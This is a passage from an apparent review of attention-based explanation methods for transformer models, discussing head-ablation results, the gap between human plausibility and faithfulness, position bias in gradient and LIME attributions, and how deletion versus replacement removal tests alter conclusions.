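Wahba and colleagues then blocked all attention to the image in the selected heads and measured the drop in the word's log-probability. The drop was between 0.21 and 0.88 on PASCAL VOC and between 0.53 and 1.75 on COCO captions, compared with at most 0.04 for the same number of random heads. They also selected heads by other criteria, including the attention mass on the image and the attention on the correct object. Heads selected by these two criteria had, on average, at most 37% of the effect of those selected by WISH. A head can therefore attend to the correct object and still have little influence on the word, and a correction that makes its map look more relevant does not increase that influence.

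When a model wrote "a" before "horse", the map for "a" often already highlighted the horse. Hiding the region highlighted for such a function word lowered the probability of the next noun more than hiding the regions for other function words did. Subtracting an average over words, which removes attention that words share, would therefore risk removing part of what the model used.

### Agreement with people

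A correction can highlight words that make more sense to people without describing more faithfully what the model used. *Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) trains a small neural network, ExpNet, to predict which words people marked as the reason for a label. ExpNet receives 24 attention weights for each token, two from each of the 12 heads in BERT's last layer. One is the weight that the classification token gives to the token, and the other is the weight that the token gives to the classification token.

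Mihaila trained it on two tasks at a time and tested it on a third. The F1 scores below measure agreement with human annotators.

| | Film reviews | Grammar | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.293 |
| Raw attention | 0.327 | 0.353 | 0.362 |
| Best of the other existing methods | 0.350 | 0.356 | 0.396 |
| ExpNet | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 |

ExpNet matched human annotations best on every task. The grammar result is less impressive, though, because choosing tokens at random beat all twelve existing methods on that task. Annotators marked an average of 15 tokens per sentence there, so a method could score fairly well by marking many tokens without identifying which ones mattered.

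These scores measure plausibility, because the annotators explained why a label was right, not why BERT chose it. In the earlier "sequel" example, annotators would mark "terrible", and ExpNet would learn to mark it too. Mihaila used only texts that BERT classified correctly, but a model can reach the right label for the wrong reason. For two of the three tasks, a language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) produced the training annotations, which are no more closely tied to BERT's own computation.

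Mihaila chose human agreement over removal tests because removal tests create unnatural inputs and risk being circular when there is no known right answer. These objections are fair, but agreement with people is still not evidence of faithfulness.

How well an explanation matches human annotations can be unrelated to how well it does in removal tests. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) compared the two for three language models that judged whether one sentence follows from another. The correlations were all between −0.04 and 0.04. With about 400 examples per model, the study could have missed a weak correlation, but probably not one above 0.14.

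### Agreement with other attribution methods

Another common check is to compare corrected attention with gradients or a similar method, as Ren and colleagues did for their corrected scores. But these methods are also biased toward certain positions and words.

In the experiment with meaningless sequences and random labels, Kamp and colleagues measured how unevenly each method's choices of the most important token were spread over the 20 positions. They used the Jensen–Shannon distance from an even spread, which is 0 for an even spread and 1 for the greatest possible departure. For ModernBERT on sequences of commas and full stops, the distance was 0.66 for plain gradients, 0.16 for integrated gradients and 0.07 for LIME. All three methods explained the same trained networks, so the differences must come at least partly from the methods.

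If raw attention and plain gradients both favour the first words of a text, they will agree well even if neither reflects what the model used. Removing the position bias from the attention weights would then lower the agreement, even if the corrected weights were more faithful. A bad correction could also raise the agreement if the corrected weights and the comparison method both favour later words.

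To spot a suspicious method, Kamp and colleagues suggest looking for the one that differs most from the others. In all six combinations of model and artificial dataset, that method also had the strongest position bias. But this check works only if most of the methods are reasonably sound, and it would not expose a bias that they share.

They also trained the models on the real task of detecting statements about cause and effect. Each text consisted of three sentences of the same kind, and the data included all six possible orders. Both models classified almost every text correctly, with F1 scores above 0.98. If position did not matter, the word ranked most important should fall in each of the three sentence positions a third of the time. For BERT, it fell slightly more often in the last sentence. These explanations may still be faithful, since BERT itself could rely more on the end of the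 text. Comparing attribution methods with one another cannot show whether it does.

Gradients also do poorly in removal tests. Basu and Chakraborty kept the top 20% of tokens according to attention or gradients, deleted the rest, and compared the results with those from random selections of the same size. Gradients did worse than random selection in 14 of 28 combinations of model and task, and attention did worse in 4. The gradients often ranked function words at the start of a sentence highest. A correction that brought attention closer to those gradients would have made attention less faithful by this test.

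### Removal tests depend on length too

Basu and Chakraborty removed tokens in two ways, and the results often differed. For example, a model rates the review "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" positive with a probability of 0.78, compared with 0.50 for an empty text. Attention highlights "gorgeous" and "seductive". When all the other words are deleted, the probability is 0.72, so these two words retain (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50) = 79% of the effect and outperform 92% of random pairs of words. When the other words are instead replaced with words from other reviews, the two words retain 39% of the effect and outperform only 68% of random pairs.

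Across seven language models and four tasks, switching between deleting and replacing tokens changed the conclusion about attention in 5 of 28 cases. The table shows how often the tokens selected by attention beat randomly selected ones.

| Model and task | Deletion | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2, whether one sentence follows from another | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama-3.2, long film reviews | 71.3% | 91.8% |
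| Qwen 2.5, whether one sentence follows from another | 77.3% | 77.5% |

Deletion usually gave the higher figure on short texts, while replacement did so for most models on long film reviews. Basu and Chakraborty think this is because deleting 80% of a long review leaves a badly damaged text, whereas replacement preserves its length. A correction for length could therefore appear to work on short texts and fail on long ones, or the reverse, only because of how the test removes tokens. When deletion and replacement agree, as they do for Qwen 2.5, the result is much easier to trust.

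The comparison with random tokens is also needed because removing almost any text does some harm. In a related test on written-out reasoning, Basu and Chakraborty compared the usual comprehensiveness score with their own for 120 combinations of model, task and measure. Most disagreements arose because the usual score was high even though random removals did just as much harm.

A fairer test of a position correction would compare each selected token with random tokens from nearby positions, rather than from the whole text. Raw attention tends to select early tokens, which have more routes through a deep model. Removing them may therefore change the output more than removing random tokens from the whole text, even if attention has picked the wrong early tokens. A test of a length correction should compare each selected passage with random passages of the same length, since masking 50 tokens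 will usually change the output more than masking 5.
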